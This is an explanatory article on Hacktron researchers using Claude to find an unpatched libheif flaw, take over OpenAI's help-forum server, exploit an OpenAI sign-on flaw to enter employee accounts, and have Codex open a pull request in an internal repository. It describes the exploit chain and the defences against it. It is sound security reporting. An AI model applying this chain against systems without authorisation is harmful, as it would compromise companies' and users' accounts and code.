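# How Hacktron used Claude to reach OpenAI employee accounts and internal code

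## What happened, and the systems involved

On 25 July 2026, three security researchers took control of the server behind the public help forum of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, and from there reached the ChatGPT accounts of OpenAI employees. Harsh Jaiswal, Mohan Pedhapati and Rahul Maini did this for Hacktron, a small security firm, with the help of Claude, the AI model of OpenAI's rival Anthropic. One employee's account was linked to OpenAI's private code. Through that link, the researchers filed a harmless proposed change in an internal repository to prove they had access, then stopped. They say they avoided learning anything sensitive. They reported the flaws the same day, and OpenAI fixed the flaw on its side about 14 hours after the first report. The public learned of it in September. *Hacking OpenAI* (rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob, 2026), which the researchers wrote under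 their online handles, gives a full account and is dated 13 September. Most press coverage starts on 18 September.

The team had begun on 23 July by looking at how the forum handles uploaded pictures, and went from the first finding to internal code in less than 72 hours. That figure appeared in headlines such as *White hat hackers breach OpenAI using Anthropic's Claude in under 72 hours* (Collins, 2026). ("White hat" hackers break into systems in order to report the weakness.) The researchers also said that anyone who logged in to the forum, customer or employee, could have lost control of their ChatGPT account, a much larger group than those whose accounts they accessed.

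Reports differ slightly on how many employees the hack affected. The researchers refer to "multiple" employees' accounts, while *Researchers used Claude to hack OpenAI* (Bradbury, 2026) describes access to one. Both can be right, since the team needed only one employee's account to reach the code.

### The researchers and their firm

Jaiswal led the research. Hacktron's *Team* page lists him as co-founder and chief research officer, with earlier finds on the servers of Meta and Apple that earned him $115,000 and $50,000. Pedhapati, co-founder and chief technical officer, presented research at the Black Hat and DEF CON security conferences in 2022 that compromised 20 widely used desktop apps, including Microsoft Teams. In 2026 the two found a flaw in BeyondTrust Remote Support, a tool for controlling computers remotely, that scored 9.9 out of 10 on the standard severity scale. Maini has no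 entry on the page, but the post on OpenAI names him as part of the team. Any estimate of what Claude contributed has to take into account that these are experienced attackers.

Built In Singapore's *Hacktron AI Inc* says the firm was founded in 2025 and has 15 employees and an office in Singapore. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) places the three researchers in India. Hacktron sells AI agents that attack a customer's software to find its weaknesses. Companies have traditionally hired people to do this periodically, in what is called a penetration test. Hacktron says its agents can do it on every change to the code. University of Cambridge's *AI-powered Cybersecurity*, an investor's announcement, reports that Hacktron raised $2.9 million in its first funding round and took in about $240,000 of revenue in its first nine months. TechIntelPro's *Hacktron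 Raises $2.9M for AI-Powered Security Testing* (2026) dates the funding news to 18 May, about two months before the intrusion.

The firm publishes research partly to attract customers. In its funding announcement, it says it plans to publish new research to "educate the market", and chief executive Zayne Zhang argues that attackers already use AI to find and exploit flaws faster than ever. In its post on OpenAI, the firm invites readers whose own software may have the same weakness to get in touch. The main account of the intrusion therefore comes from a firm that profits from interest in AI-driven security testing. Press reports only slightly offset this, because they rely on the same post and the same three people. According to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic's Claude helped cybersecurity researchers breach OpenAI* (2026), *The Wall Street Journal* reported the story first, after interviewing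 the researchers.

Some parts of the account do have support from elsewhere:

- OpenAI accepted that it had a flaw in its own systems, fixed it, and on 1 September paid a $6,500 reward. Its comment on the payment, which Hacktron reprints, says that the award "recognizes the OpenAI-side finding, not the actions against Discourse". (Discourse is the company that supplies the forum.) That sentence concedes the flaw, and it also takes for granted that the researchers had acted against the forum.
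- Discourse published a security advisory on 28 July, with a patch and instructions for rebuilding affected installations.
- The image-decoding library where the attack began is open source, and so is the operating system that shipped an unrepaired copy of it. Outsiders can check the bug and the missing fix without relying on Hacktron at all.

There is some evidence for the pull request (the proposed change to OpenAI's code), though it is weaker. The researchers say they removed the link to it from their post at OpenAI's request, and OpenAI would have had little reason to ask if no such pull request existed. OpenAI could also easily have denied the story. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Teams With Hacktron to Test Connections to Third-Party Services* (2026) reports that OpenAI instead took Hacktron on as a partner in November to test its connections to outside services. The 72-hour figure, the researchers'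 restraint once inside, and the division of labour between them and Claude rest chiefly on the researchers' word. Hacktron has the most commercial interest in the last of these.

OpenAI had dealt with Hacktron before. *Pwning OpenAI Atlas*, by Pedhapati and sudi, describes a flaw in Atlas, OpenAI's web browser with a built-in AI agent. A malicious web page could control the user's tabs and watch which addresses the browser opened, which let it capture the codes that log people in to other sites, including GitHub. OpenAI fixed the flaw and paid $5,000. That attack also started from a bug in an OpenAI forum, though a different one.

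### The forum and its login button

OpenAI's help forum, community.openai.com, runs on Discourse, an open-source forum program. The company that makes it, also called Discourse, hosts the forum for OpenAI. The server the researchers took over therefore belonged to a supplier, and this later affected what OpenAI was willing to pay for.

Like nearly all software, Discourse relies on code written by other people, called dependencies, which usually have dependencies of their own. When a forum user uploaded a picture in certain formats, Discourse passed the file to ImageMagick, a toolkit for converting images, which passed it to libheif, a library that decodes those formats. Few people who run a Discourse forum will have had reason to think about libheif, but a memory bug in it meant that a specially made picture could give an attacker remote code execution, the ability to run commands of their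 choosing on someone else's server over a network. Few server flaws are worse, because someone who can run commands on a machine can generally read what it stores and change how it behaves. The researchers report that they also got administrative access to the forum.

The researchers wanted access to the help forum because of its login button, since most of the forum's content is already public. Users can choose "Sign in with OpenAI", a form of single sign-on (SSO), which lets one account log a person in to several services. The forum sends the user to OpenAI's login service, which establishes who the user is and sends them back with a confirmation that the forum accepts, so the forum does not have to check a password itself.

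In a secure sign-on setup, the forum relies on OpenAI to identify users, but nothing it receives from OpenAI can open their OpenAI accounts. An attacker who takes over the forum therefore can't use it to get into those accounts. The researchers had studied OpenAI's services and suspected that this protection was missing, so they targeted the forum. A flaw in OpenAI's sign-on system did let them go from the forum to the ChatGPT and Codex accounts of people who had logged in there.

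### From an account to the code

ChatGPT is OpenAI's chatbot, and Codex is its coding agent, a program that can read and change code when a user asks it to. OpenAI offers connectors that let ChatGPT or Codex act in other services with the user's permissions. For example, a user can connect Slack, a workplace messaging service, to have the assistant look through their messages, or GitHub to have Codex work on their team's code.

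An intruder who gets into an account can also use its connectors. The researchers describe what they could "theoretically access" as huge, and name GitHub, Slack and email. Access to each service depended on whether the employee had connected it and what that employee could do there. GitHub is the only connection they describe using.

GitHub is an online service where programmers store code in repositories and work on it together. A company groups its repositories under an organisation, which controls who can see and change them. The employee's Codex account was connected to OpenAI's organisation, and through it to a private monorepo, a single repository that holds many of a company's projects. The Express Tribune calls this one the central vault for the core source code of all OpenAI's AI systems. The researchers call it only "OpenAI's internal monorepo" and don't list its contents. Source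 code is also distinct from the trained models, which AI companies normally store separately.

To show what they had reached, the researchers had the employee's Codex open a pull request, which is a proposed change to a repository that others can see and that takes effect only if someone with the authority to do so accepts it. This was a sensible choice of proof because OpenAI could find the pull request in its own records, no working code changed, and the researchers didn't need to copy a confidential file. They give the pull request's number as 1,186,742. GitHub numbers pull requests and issues (bug reports and the like) in a single series for each repository, so people and programs at OpenAI had already filed more than a million of them in this one.

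The team then added this evidence to the report it had already submitted through OpenAI's bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting security flaws in a stated set of systems that they may test. OpenAI runs the programme through Bugcrowd, a company that handles such reports. The forum was not among the systems covered.

### The nine links

Security people call an attack of this kind an exploit chain: the attacker uses several weaknesses one after another, and each gives the access that the next one needs. rootxharsh and colleagues count nine links in theirs, and count them generously, since they include every system that the attack passed through:

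1. libheif, the library that decodes the image
2. Debian, the operating system that supplied libheif without a needed security fix
3. ImageMagick, the toolkit that uses libheif
4. Discourse, the forum software, which accepts image uploads
5. community.openai.com, OpenAI's forum
6. OpenAI's single sign-on, with its identity flaw
7. ChatGPT and Codex accounts
8. GitHub, connected to an employee's account
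9. OpenAI's internal repositories

The researchers count only two "critical vulnerabilities", the bug in libheif and the flaw in OpenAI's sign-on. The developers of libheif had changed the faulty code the year before, but Debian had not backported the fix, that is, copied it into the older version that its users still ran. Slashdot's *Gemini Breached Three Outside Systems, and Claude-Using Researchers Breached OpenAI* (2026) notes that the gap affected both Debian 12 and Debian 13, and that Discourse built its standard installation on Debian 12. The fix had therefore not reached the forum, which depended on Debian and Discourse for it, and OpenAI runs neither project.

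The systems in the later part of the chain were mostly OpenAI's, and they worked as intended apart from the sign-on flaw. Codex is meant to let employees work on their company's code and to do what the account holder asks. Once the researchers were inside an employee's account, they needed no further exploit to have Codex open a pull request.

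## How an uploaded image gave control of the forum server

To gain control of the forum, the researchers looked for a weakness in one of Discourse's dependencies. They didn't expect to succeed by attacking Discourse's own code, which they had examined before and which rootxharsh and colleagues call "not an easy target". When Discourse hands a file to another program, that program runs on the forum's server, usually with the forum's permissions, so a flaw in it can give an attacker as much access as a flaw in Discourse would.

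Discourse itself sometimes has serious flaws. Intruder's *CVE-2026-55420* (2026), an entry in a security company's database, describes one that became public on 9 July, two weeks before the team started on the forum. In some non-default configurations, an attacker could upload a PDF that made the server run commands. Discourse had released patches, and an attacker can't count on finding a forum configured that way. But that flaw also involved ImageMagick, so the handling of uploaded files was a sensible place to look for another.

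### The path of a HEIC picture

Discourse normally checks an uploaded picture with FastImage, a small library that reads only enough of a file to determine its type and dimensions. FastImage is written in Ruby, which guards against memory errors, so a malformed file is unlikely to do much harm at this stage.

FastImage could not read HEIF, the family of formats that includes HEIC. *Falla libheif OpenAI* (Blanco, 2026) points out that iPhones save photos as HEIC by default. Many browsers can't display HEIC, so a forum that wants to accept pictures from phones has to convert them, and Discourse sent these files to ImageMagick and libheif for that reason. Converting a picture means decoding all of it, which is much more work than reading its dimensions. Anyone who could upload a picture could therefore choose exactly what libheif had to process.

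The attacker needed an account, which is easy to get on a help forum for OpenAI's customers. *HEIF Heist*, Hacktron's page on its wider research into libheif, lists the Discourse flaw as "authenticated", meaning it works only for someone who has logged in.

Discourse stopped using ImageMagick to check images in 2016, after researchers disclosed a flaw in the software that let a malicious picture run commands on a server. In *ImageMagick CVE-2016–3714*, a thread on Discourse's own forum, a developer reports switching the check to FastImage. The developer adds that the "real fix" is to put a repaired ImageMagick into the base image, the bundle of system software under the forum, and that ImageMagick's makers don't seem to have released one yet. HEIC conversion later exposed ImageMagick to unchecked files again. By 2026 the forum again needed other developers to repair a component, this time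 a library that ImageMagick relied on.

### What goes wrong in memory

A program that opens an image has to store the pixels in memory. The amount of memory needed isn't clear until the program has read part of the file, so it reserves a block while it runs, in an area called the heap. A heap buffer overflow happens when the program writes more data into the block than fits. The excess overwrites whatever is stored next to the block, which might be part of another image or data that controls what the program does next. Usually the program crashes, but an attacker who has chosen the excess data carefully can sometimes keep it running and make it follow the attacker's instructions.

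Many programming languages prevent this by checking each write against the size of the block. C and C++ leave that check to the programmer, which makes programs fast and is one reason people write image decoders in them. The programmer then has to get every size calculation right. In a decoder, those calculations use numbers from the image file, such as the picture's width and height or the number of bits for each colour, and a stranger may have chosen all of them.

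HEIF is also a complicated format. One file can contain a picture cut into tiles, a mask that makes parts of it transparent, several pictures laid over each other, or a whole sequence. Each of these needs its own code. UbuntuUpdates, a site that tracks changes to the Ubuntu operating system, lists flaws from 2026 in libheif's handling of tiles, masks and sequences. Hacktron expects more flaws to be found, which seems likely given that list.

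Decoders can also read past the end of a block, which programmers call an over-read. This can crash the program or copy neighbouring data into the converted picture, where the attacker can see it, but it doesn't change anything in memory. According to rootxharsh and colleagues, the flaw on the forum let them both read and write outside the block. An attacker who can do both can find out what is in memory and where before changing it, which makes it much easier to take control of the program.

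### How the fix failed to reach the forum

According to rootxharsh and colleagues, libheif's developers changed the faulty code in 2025, but nothing in the commit (the recorded change) marked it as a security fix.

The missing label matters because Debian's volunteers use such labels to find security fixes. A stable release of Debian generally keeps the same version of each program for years, so that updates don't break things for users. When a program's developers fix a security flaw in a newer version, the volunteers backport the fix to the older one. They can't study every change to tens of thousands of programs, so they rely heavily on public warnings, above all CVE numbers, which identify known flaws in a shared international catalogue. For example, a message from Salvatore, of Debian's security team, to the maintainers of Debian's libheif package reports a flaw numbered CVE-2025-68431,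 links to the developers' fix, and asks the maintainers to cite the number when they fix the flaw. A fix with no number is unlikely to prompt such a message.

An attacker can identify a security fix that isn't labeled as one by comparing the old and new code, which are both public, and asking why the developers changed something. The researchers had Claude inspect the copy of libheif that came with Discourse, and Claude found that it was missing security fixes.

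Installing a newer version of libheif avoids this problem, because a new version contains every change, labelled or not. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates reports of security flaws, urged software makers to move to version 1.21.0 or later because of a different libheif bug. That version came out around the end of 2025. If the developers had made their unlabelled change before then, anyone who followed the advice would have received the change without knowing.

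Even a fix in Debian would not have reached the forum by itself. Discourse supplies its software as a Docker image, a package that contains the forum and the system files it needs. The image keeps the copy of libheif it was built with until somebody builds a new one. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Von der Backport-Lücke zum OpenAI-Konto* that Discourse's developers would not have found libheif in their lockfiles. A lockfile records the exact versions of the libraries that a project installs through its own tools, and libheif had come in with ImageMagick and Debian.

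Cornelißen and Blanco both say that Debian 12 came with libheif 1.19.7. But Debian's package page, *libheif*, lists 1.15.1 as the regular version for Debian 12, and 1.19.7 only in an optional archive of newer software. (Debian uses the word "backports" for this archive too, although it holds whole new versions of programs, not single fixes.) So if the forum was running 1.19.7, the package probably came from that archive.

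The newer package wasn't safer in every respect. Debian's *CVE-2026-47178* describes a flaw introduced in libheif 1.16.0 and fixed in 1.22.0, a range that includes 1.19.7 but not 1.15.1. According to Ubuntu's *USN-8479-1* (2026), an attacker might be able to use this flaw to run code.

### Which flaw it was

Cornelißen checked Hacktron's account against the published advisories and identified the forum flaw as CVE-2026-32882, which became public on 19 May 2026. This is hard to reconcile with the researchers' report in two ways.

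The release dates don't fit a simple account in which the developers changed the code during 2025. CVE-2026-32882 affects libheif up to version 1.21.2, and version 1.22.0 fixed it. A change made in 2025 should normally have been in 1.21.0 already, though it could have waited on a separate branch or missed that release.

The other problem is that Debian's *CVE-2026-32882* describes the flaw as an over-read and doesn't mention writing to memory. When libheif lays one picture over another, and the transparency data has a different precision from the colours, it uses the wrong row length and reads past the end of the transparency data. The listed consequences are a crash and a possible leak of nearby memory. NVD's *CVE-2026-32882 Detail*, the US government's entry, has the same description, so it isn't independent confirmation.

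Other known flaws in libheif match the researchers' account in some respects but not in others:

| Flaw | What happens | Repaired in libheif version | Changed in 2025? | Allows writing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-68431 | Reads too far when overlaying pictures | 1.21.0 | Yes | No |
| CVE-2026-32882 | Reads too far when overlaying pictures | 1.22.0 | Unlikely | No |
| CVE-2026-32740 | Writes too far when assembling tiles | Later than 1.21.2 | Unlikely | Yes |

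CVE-2025-68431 fits Cornelißen's explanation in both its date and its location in the code. But it doesn't sound like an unlabelled fix, because it had a CVE number and a public advisory, which CIRCL, Luxembourg's centre for computer security incidents, lists under a title that calls it a potential over-read. CVE-2026-32740 is a true heap buffer overflow, and Red Hat's *CVE-2026-32740* warns that an attacker might be able to use it to run code, but its fix seems to have come too late.

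The researchers most likely used a bug that had no CVE number at the time because libheif's developers had fixed it without announcing a security flaw, or perhaps without realizing it was one. They may also have combined several bugs, since they mention missing "fixes". Cornelißen could still be right if the public description of CVE-2026-32882 understates what the flaw allows, though that would not resolve the problem with the date. Such descriptions often cover only what the person who found the flaw managed to demonstrate.

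Debian and Discourse are more to blame if the flaw was CVE-2026-32882, because they had a little over two months of public warning before the intrusion. If it was instead a flaw repaired without being labelled as a security fix, they had no warning, and a scan for known flaws would have missed it.

Debian was slow to fix even the libheif flaws that had CVE numbers. Its security update *DSA-6417-1*, which Cornelißen dates to 8 August, repairs twelve libheif flaws. One of them, CVE-2025-68431, the subject of Salvatore's message, had been public since December. Ubuntu takes much of its software from Debian, yet UbuntuUpdates lists a change note for CVE-2026-32882 dated 16 June, more than seven weeks before Debian's update. A clear label on the 2025 commit would have helped, but Debian might well not have shipped the fix by July even then.

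The August update also covered only Debian 13, so a forum built on Debian 12 could not have got the fix from it. Debian still lists the Debian 12 package as vulnerable to CVE-2026-32882. For Debian 13, the project has since replaced the old libheif with a much newer version, 1.23.6. Debian does not usually do this, and may have done it because backporting so many fixes had become too much work.

### Rebuilding the forum and isolating the decoder

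Discourse had a fix ready on 27 July, the day before it published its advisory, GHSA-vhm9-85gw-x335. Debian's update was still more than a week away, so Discourse must have fixed the vulnerability without it. The company patched the forums it hosts, including OpenAI's. People who run Discourse on their own servers had to install the fix themselves.

An ordinary update might not have been enough for people who host their own forums. Updating Discourse from its web page mainly replaces the forum's own code and may leave the old Docker image in place, so a forum could have had the latest Discourse and still been running the vulnerable libheif decoder. rootxharsh and colleagues therefore tell administrators to rebuild the whole installation from the command line. The same problem arose in November with a flaw in Ruby. Discourse's *Ruby2Shell and Nginx2Root response* (2026) asks people who host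 their own forums to do another command-line rebuild and explains how to check the image's version.

Discourse also put its image processing in a sandbox, which restricts the files, programs and network connections a program can use. This is meant to limit the damage if a decoder has another flaw. ImageMagick already ran as a separate command, but that gives little protection by itself, because a command normally inherits the permissions of the program that starts it. Docker doesn't solve this either, because it separates the forum from other software on the same machine, and the attacker's target was the forum itself.

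If the forum had decoded images in a strict sandbox, the malicious picture would still have caused the overflow in libheif, and the researchers might still have taken control of the decoder. But the decoder could have done little except read one picture and write another. To reach the forum's data and administrative functions, the researchers would have needed another flaw, either in the sandbox or in the operating system around it. Needing that second flaw might have stopped the attack, and would at least have made it harder to finish in three days.

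How well this works depends on how strict the sandbox is. If one process handles pictures from many users in turn, an over-read might still leak one person's picture to another, which is a good reason to use short-lived, "ephemeral" sandboxes, as Hacktron recommends. Hacktron also advises services to turn off HEIF decoding if they don't need it, which is cruder but removes this route altogether. Discourse had restricted ImageMagick to a list of approved formats after the PDF flaw earlier in July, according to an automated summary on Intruder's page. Such a list keeps attackers away from obscure decoders, but it can't help when the flaw is in a format the forum chooses to accept.

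Sandboxing the image decoder also does not protect a forum against attackers who get in another way, such as through a flaw in Discourse's own code or with an administrator's stolen password. Until OpenAI fixed its sign-on flaw, any of these routes to the server would have worked just as well for an intruder.

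## From the forum to employee accounts and internal code

Control of the forum server also gave the researchers access to the ChatGPT and Codex accounts of people who had logged in there, because OpenAI's sign-on system had a separate flaw. Trent (2026), in *Claude Didn’t Hack OpenAI. OpenAI’s OpSec Did*, argues that this flaw mattered more than the image bug, since without it the break-in would have ended at the forum.

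### How single sign-on should contain a break-in

The details vary between systems, but single sign-on usually works like this:

1. The user clicks the login button. The forum sends the user's browser to the identity provider, the service that checks who people are (here OpenAI's, at auth.openai.com), along with an identifier for the forum.
2. The identity provider asks for a password and perhaps a second proof, such as a code from a phone. It can skip this if the user has already logged in.
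3. The identity provider sends the browser back to the forum with a code that works once and expires quickly.
4. The forum's server passes this code to the identity provider, together with a secret that only the forum should have, and receives a signed message called a token. The token contains the user's identity, the name of the service it is meant for and an expiry time.
5. The forum checks all of this and logs the user in.

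Checking which service a token was made for, which programmers call an audience check, keeps a break-in at one service from spreading to others. A token made for the forum carries OpenAI's genuine signature, so it would also pass a signature check at ChatGPT. ChatGPT has to reject the token because it names the forum. Tokens can also carry permissions, such as reading the user's email address, and a forum needs very few of those.

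An intruder who controls the forum's server can get anything it holds, including its secret and any tokens it has kept. That is enough to impersonate any member on the forum, but not on ChatGPT, where OpenAI's own servers control access.

### What is public about OpenAI's flaw

The public knows what the flaw allowed but not how it worked. rootxharsh and colleagues call it an "SSO misconfiguration in OpenAI's identity infrastructure". Their post has a section on the libheif bug but none on the sign-on flaw. The Hacker News, a security news site, noted on 19 September that OpenAI had not publicly described the flaw. OpenAI didn't respond when Plumb (2026) asked for comment later that month for *Monorepos make coding agents more useful*. The company doesn't seem to have explained the flaw since.

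According to Plumb, the researchers could take over the accounts of people who had logged in to the forum "without further interaction", so the victims did not have to click a link or approve anything. A strong password would presumably not have protected them, since the attack didn't involve guessing one.

The flaw was OpenAI's, not Discourse's, and Trent reports that the researchers said so explicitly. The order of the repairs is consistent with this, since OpenAI fixed its part of the chain without waiting for the forum software to change. Trent adds that a break-in at any other service using the same sign-in would have had the same result. If that is right, the libheif bug was only one possible way in, and an attacker could have started from the weakest connected service.

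Several common mistakes can produce a flaw like this, though nothing public shows which of them, if any, OpenAI made. ChatGPT might have accepted tokens without checking which service they were meant for. The login service might have given the forum tokens with far more permissions than a forum needs, which is an easy mistake when a company thinks of the forum as its own even though a supplier runs the server. Or the login service might have let the forum trade its tokens for ones that worked elsewhere. Trent describes the step as "token reuse", which would fit any of these, but that is Trent's reading and not a published finding.

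Another common mistake is to set a login cookie, the small piece of data that keeps a browser logged in, for every address ending in openai.com. The browser will then send it to community.openai.com as well. This explanation fits the reports less well, because a browser sends cookies only when its user visits a site, which would count as further interaction, and a cookie for openai.com would not reach a service at another company's address.

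### One employee or several

The researchers entered several employees' accounts and used one of them to reach the code. The Hacker News also says "several", but Bradbury and some news reports, including CBS News' *AI security experts say they used Claude to hack ChatGPT*, mention only one. *用魔法打败魔法，OpenAI被Claude“黑了*, an article by 李 on a Chinese financial news site, attributes the one-account version to *The Wall Street Journal*.

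The researchers' post, the only first-hand account, explains the difference. It first refers to employees in the plural, then to "the employee's Codex" when it describes the pull request. The articles that mention one employee go on to describe the internal code, so they are most likely about that account. The researchers don't say exactly how many employee accounts they reached or whether the others were also connected to GitHub.

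### How Codex opened the pull request

Once in the employee's account, the researchers could give Codex instructions as the employee. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI Codex vulnerability enabled GitHub token theft via command injection, report finds* (2026), when a user gives Codex instructions, it starts a container (an isolated workspace that OpenAI manages), copies the repository into it, and accesses GitHub with a short-lived token.

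The article is about an earlier flaw, found by researchers at the security company BeyondTrust, that could have exposed those GitHub tokens to theft. Short expiry times are a good defence against theft because a stolen token soon stops working. But short expiry times didn't stop Hacktron's researchers, who didn't need to steal a GitHub token because they could ask Codex to do a task and Codex would get a fresh token for it.

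To GitHub, the request would have looked like ordinary work by an authorized employee. The timing was perhaps a little odd, since the researchers date this part of the intrusion to between 13:30 and 15:30 UTC on 25 July, early on a Saturday morning at OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco. But people at software companies work at all hours, and agents can run while their owners sleep.

Trent reports that the pull request changed a README, a text file that describes a project. Even if OpenAI had accepted it, no program would have behaved differently. But it proved that the account could propose changes to the private repository. Programmers usually propose a change by putting it on a branch, a separate line of work that doesn't affect the main version of the code until someone merges the branch.

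A pull request can do some harm before anyone accepts it. Many companies automatically test each one as soon as it arrives, so a malicious change might run on the company's test machines before anyone reviews it. No source reports that the researchers tried this, or that OpenAI's repository would have allowed it.

It is harder to establish whether the researchers saw any code. Codex normally copies a repository before changing it, so at least some of OpenAI's code probably went into the container. But the container was OpenAI's, and Codex could have edited a README for the researchers without showing them anything else. Plumb says they stopped short of reading the source code. *The Wall Street Journal*, as 李 relays it, says they could read it, which is compatible with Plumb's account.

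CBS News goes further and says that the access let Hacktron "retrieve key data on where the source code was stored and managed". This is probably a loose way of saying that the researchers had found the repository. They published its name and its place in OpenAI's GitHub organisation, and both would fit that description. On this reading, the phrase doesn't contradict their claim that they avoided sensitive information, although it may seem to. OpenAI should be able to check this from its records of the requests made to Codex from the account.

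### How far the access went

The reports often don't distinguish between what the researchers did and what they could have done. The table separates the two and also lists some things that readers might assume happened but no source reports.

| | What | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Done | Entered several employees' ChatGPT accounts | rootxharsh and colleagues |
| Done | Had one employee's Codex open pull request 1186742 in the repository openai/openai | rootxharsh and colleagues |
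| Possible, according to Hacktron | Taking over the account of anyone who logged in to the forum | rootxharsh and colleagues |
| Possible, according to Hacktron | Using services connected to those accounts, including GitHub, Slack and email | rootxharsh and colleagues, who call this theoretical |
| Possible, by inference | Copying private repositories | 李, relaying *The Wall Street Journal*, says the team could read private software, and what someone can read they can generally copy |
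| Not shown by any source | Access to model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model | The reported access was to a code repository |
| Not shown by any source | Taking customers' data | The accounts that the researchers report entering belonged to employees |
| Not shown by any source | Merging a change into OpenAI's code | The researchers report only opening the pull request |

The last three rows are only somewhat reassuring, because the researchers chose where to stop, and nobody has reported that a control at OpenAI stopped them. A hostile intruder with the same access would have had little interest in a README and would have looked for code worth stealing, or for passwords and keys left in it.

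The other connected services could have given further access. 李 reports that, by Hacktron's account, users may have linked Outlook, Gmail and Google Drive as well as GitHub and Slack. Email is especially useful to an intruder because many websites let people reset their passwords through it. Workplace messages often contain links and credentials that nobody meant to keep there. The researchers don't say which of these services the employees had connected.

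Erik Avakian, a former chief information security officer for the state of Pennsylvania, told Plumb that coding agents also make such an intrusion worse because they can search a large body of code and work out how its parts fit together much faster than a human attacker could. An intruder would normally need time to find the important parts of an unfamiliar monorepo, but this one could ask the employee's Codex to find them.

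### Controls that could have stopped the spread

The most direct remedy is to make each proof of identity work at only one service. If ChatGPT had rejected proofs from the forum, the researchers could not have used the sign-on system to get any further. This control also does the most for customers because it protects everyone who logs in. An intruder who broke into the forum could still put a fake login page at a genuine openai.com address and collect passwords from people who trusted it, but that takes longer, depends on people visiting the page, and gives them a chance to notice.

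A missing audience check is hard to find before an attacker does, because everybody who should be able to log in still can. Someone has to try a token where it shouldn't be accepted and see whether it works. In *The Defender's Window*, Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, writes that the company uses its own models to look continuously for possible attack paths, including "overly privileged identities, or unintentional trust boundaries". A forum login that opens an employee's Codex account seems to be a good example of both.

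Separate accounts for staff would have limited the damage even with the flaw in place. Trent recommends that people use different identities for community sites and production work. An OpenAI employee would then answer questions on the forum with one account and use Codex on internal code with another. An attacker who took over the forum account would have reached a ChatGPT account with no company code attached. This works only if the login system enforces it, because people with two accounts tend to use whichever is already open. It also doesn't protect customers, who may have connected their own companies' code to the account they use on the forum.

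Avakian gives the usual advice to narrow connectors' permissions, so that an agent that only needs to read code can't change it. That rule would have prevented the pull request, but the code would still have been readable. GitHub lets a company restrict an app to selected repositories, but Plumb points out that this helps less with a monorepo. Permissions apply to the whole repository, so an app that can read one project in it can read them all.

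GitHub can also require the people responsible for a piece of code to review a change before anyone merges it. Such rules might well have kept a malicious change out of OpenAI's products, but they don't limit what an intruder can read. The pull request therefore demonstrated the kind of access that companies already have good ways to control. For a company whose code is valuable to rivals, an intruder reading that code may be the bigger danger.

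Avakian recommends keeping code that needs different levels of protection in separate repositories. But companies use monorepos because a programmer can change several projects together, and a coding agent is more useful when it can see how they all fit. Carmi Levy, an independent technology analyst who also spoke to Plumb, calls a monorepo a "monolithic target" when one identity has broad access to it.

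Avakian also advises companies to give agents their own identities, separate from employees', and to list every credential that an agent can use. An agent with its own identity is easier to restrict, and its actions are easier to pick out in the logs. But a separate identity would not necessarily have stopped Hacktron, because anyone who takes over an employee's ChatGPT account can instruct any agent that the employee can still instruct through it.

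For that reason, the riskiest actions need a fresh check that the right person is asking. For example, OpenAI could have required the employee to touch a physical security key before Codex first opened a private repository from an unfamiliar device. The researchers had access to the employee's account but wouldn't have had the key. A confirmation button in ChatGPT wouldn't have stopped them, because they could have clicked it themselves.

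Approvals also have to be hard to turn off. The Hacker News describes a flaw called AgentForger, which the security company Zenity Labs found in ChatGPT's tools for building workplace agents. If an employee clicked a malicious link, an attacker could create an agent with the employee's access and with approvals switched off. OpenAI had fixed the flaw by 8 June, some weeks before Hacktron's intrusion.

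Asking for a security key at every step would make Codex close to useless, since much of its value comes from working for long periods unsupervised. People who see too many security key requests also start to approve them without reading. A company would probably have to limit the check to a few events, such as connecting a new repository or using an agent from a new device. An intruder who took over a session just after the employee passed the check might still get through.

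## What Claude did and what the researchers did

The researchers decided what to attack and which route to try. Claude found the flaw in the image library and did much of the work of turning it into a usable attack.

| Step | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Choosing OpenAI as a target | The researchers |
| Suspecting that the forum led to other OpenAI services | The researchers |
| Choosing the image-upload path | The researchers |
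| Finding that libheif lacked security fixes | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| First attempts at an exploit | The researchers and Opus 4.8, without a reliable result |
| Working exploit | The researchers and Claude Opus 5 |
| Finding the sign-on flaw | The researchers, who mention no model |
| Opening the pull request | OpenAI's Codex, on the researchers' instructions |

The table relies on the researchers' own account, in which they write "we" for most steps. Hacktron builds AI agents, so "we" could include work done by software. But the researchers name Claude where it made a discovery, so they probably made the other choices themselves.

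These choices took much longer than the attack. rootxharsh and colleagues write that the team, led by Jaiswal, had started looking for flaws at leading AI companies "a few months" earlier. By the time they opened a session with Opus 4.8, they had narrowed the problem down to one library, libheif. They gave Claude the Discourse Docker image and asked it to check the installed copy for security issues.

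The request was easy to write, but knowing to ask about libheif was hard. Claude then had to read a large amount of unfamiliar code and work out which changes were missing and why they mattered. This is slow work for a person, and the researchers say only that it took Claude "a while".

### Who found the sign-on flaw

The researchers credit their own team with finding the sign-on flaw. They suspected it before they could test for it, and they attacked the forum to find out whether they were right.

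The timing also suggests that they knew what to look for. They controlled the forum server between 05:00 and 06:00 UTC on 25 July and reported to OpenAI between 08:00 and 10:00, after confirming that the problem reached other OpenAI products. So the second flaw took them a few hours at most, compared with about two days for the first. They may have used Claude for some of this, for example to read through the forum's configuration, but they don't mention it in their account.

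A model would be more useful on the image flaw because Discourse and libheif are open source. The team could run a private copy and let Claude work on it by trial and error. OpenAI's login service runs only on OpenAI's servers, so outsiders have no copy to practise on, and every experiment risks touching real accounts or setting off an alarm.

### Whether the team also used OpenAI's models

Hacktron used an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in its wider libheif research, which it calls HEIF Heist. According to Johnson (2026), in *Researchers use AI to find widespread software decoder flaw*, Hacktron says its researchers "led" this work, "assisted by Hacktron Harness, GPT-5.6 Sol, and Opus 5". A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, runs its commands and shows it the results.

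The researchers' post on the OpenAI attack refers only to Claude models. The team most likely started using GPT-5.6 when they moved on to other companies' products, though they may have used it earlier, since Pedhapati was testing it on a different problem at around that time. Johnson's article covers both the attack and the wider research, so a reader could easily conclude that the team used an OpenAI model to break into OpenAI's forum.

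### From Opus 4.8 to Opus 5

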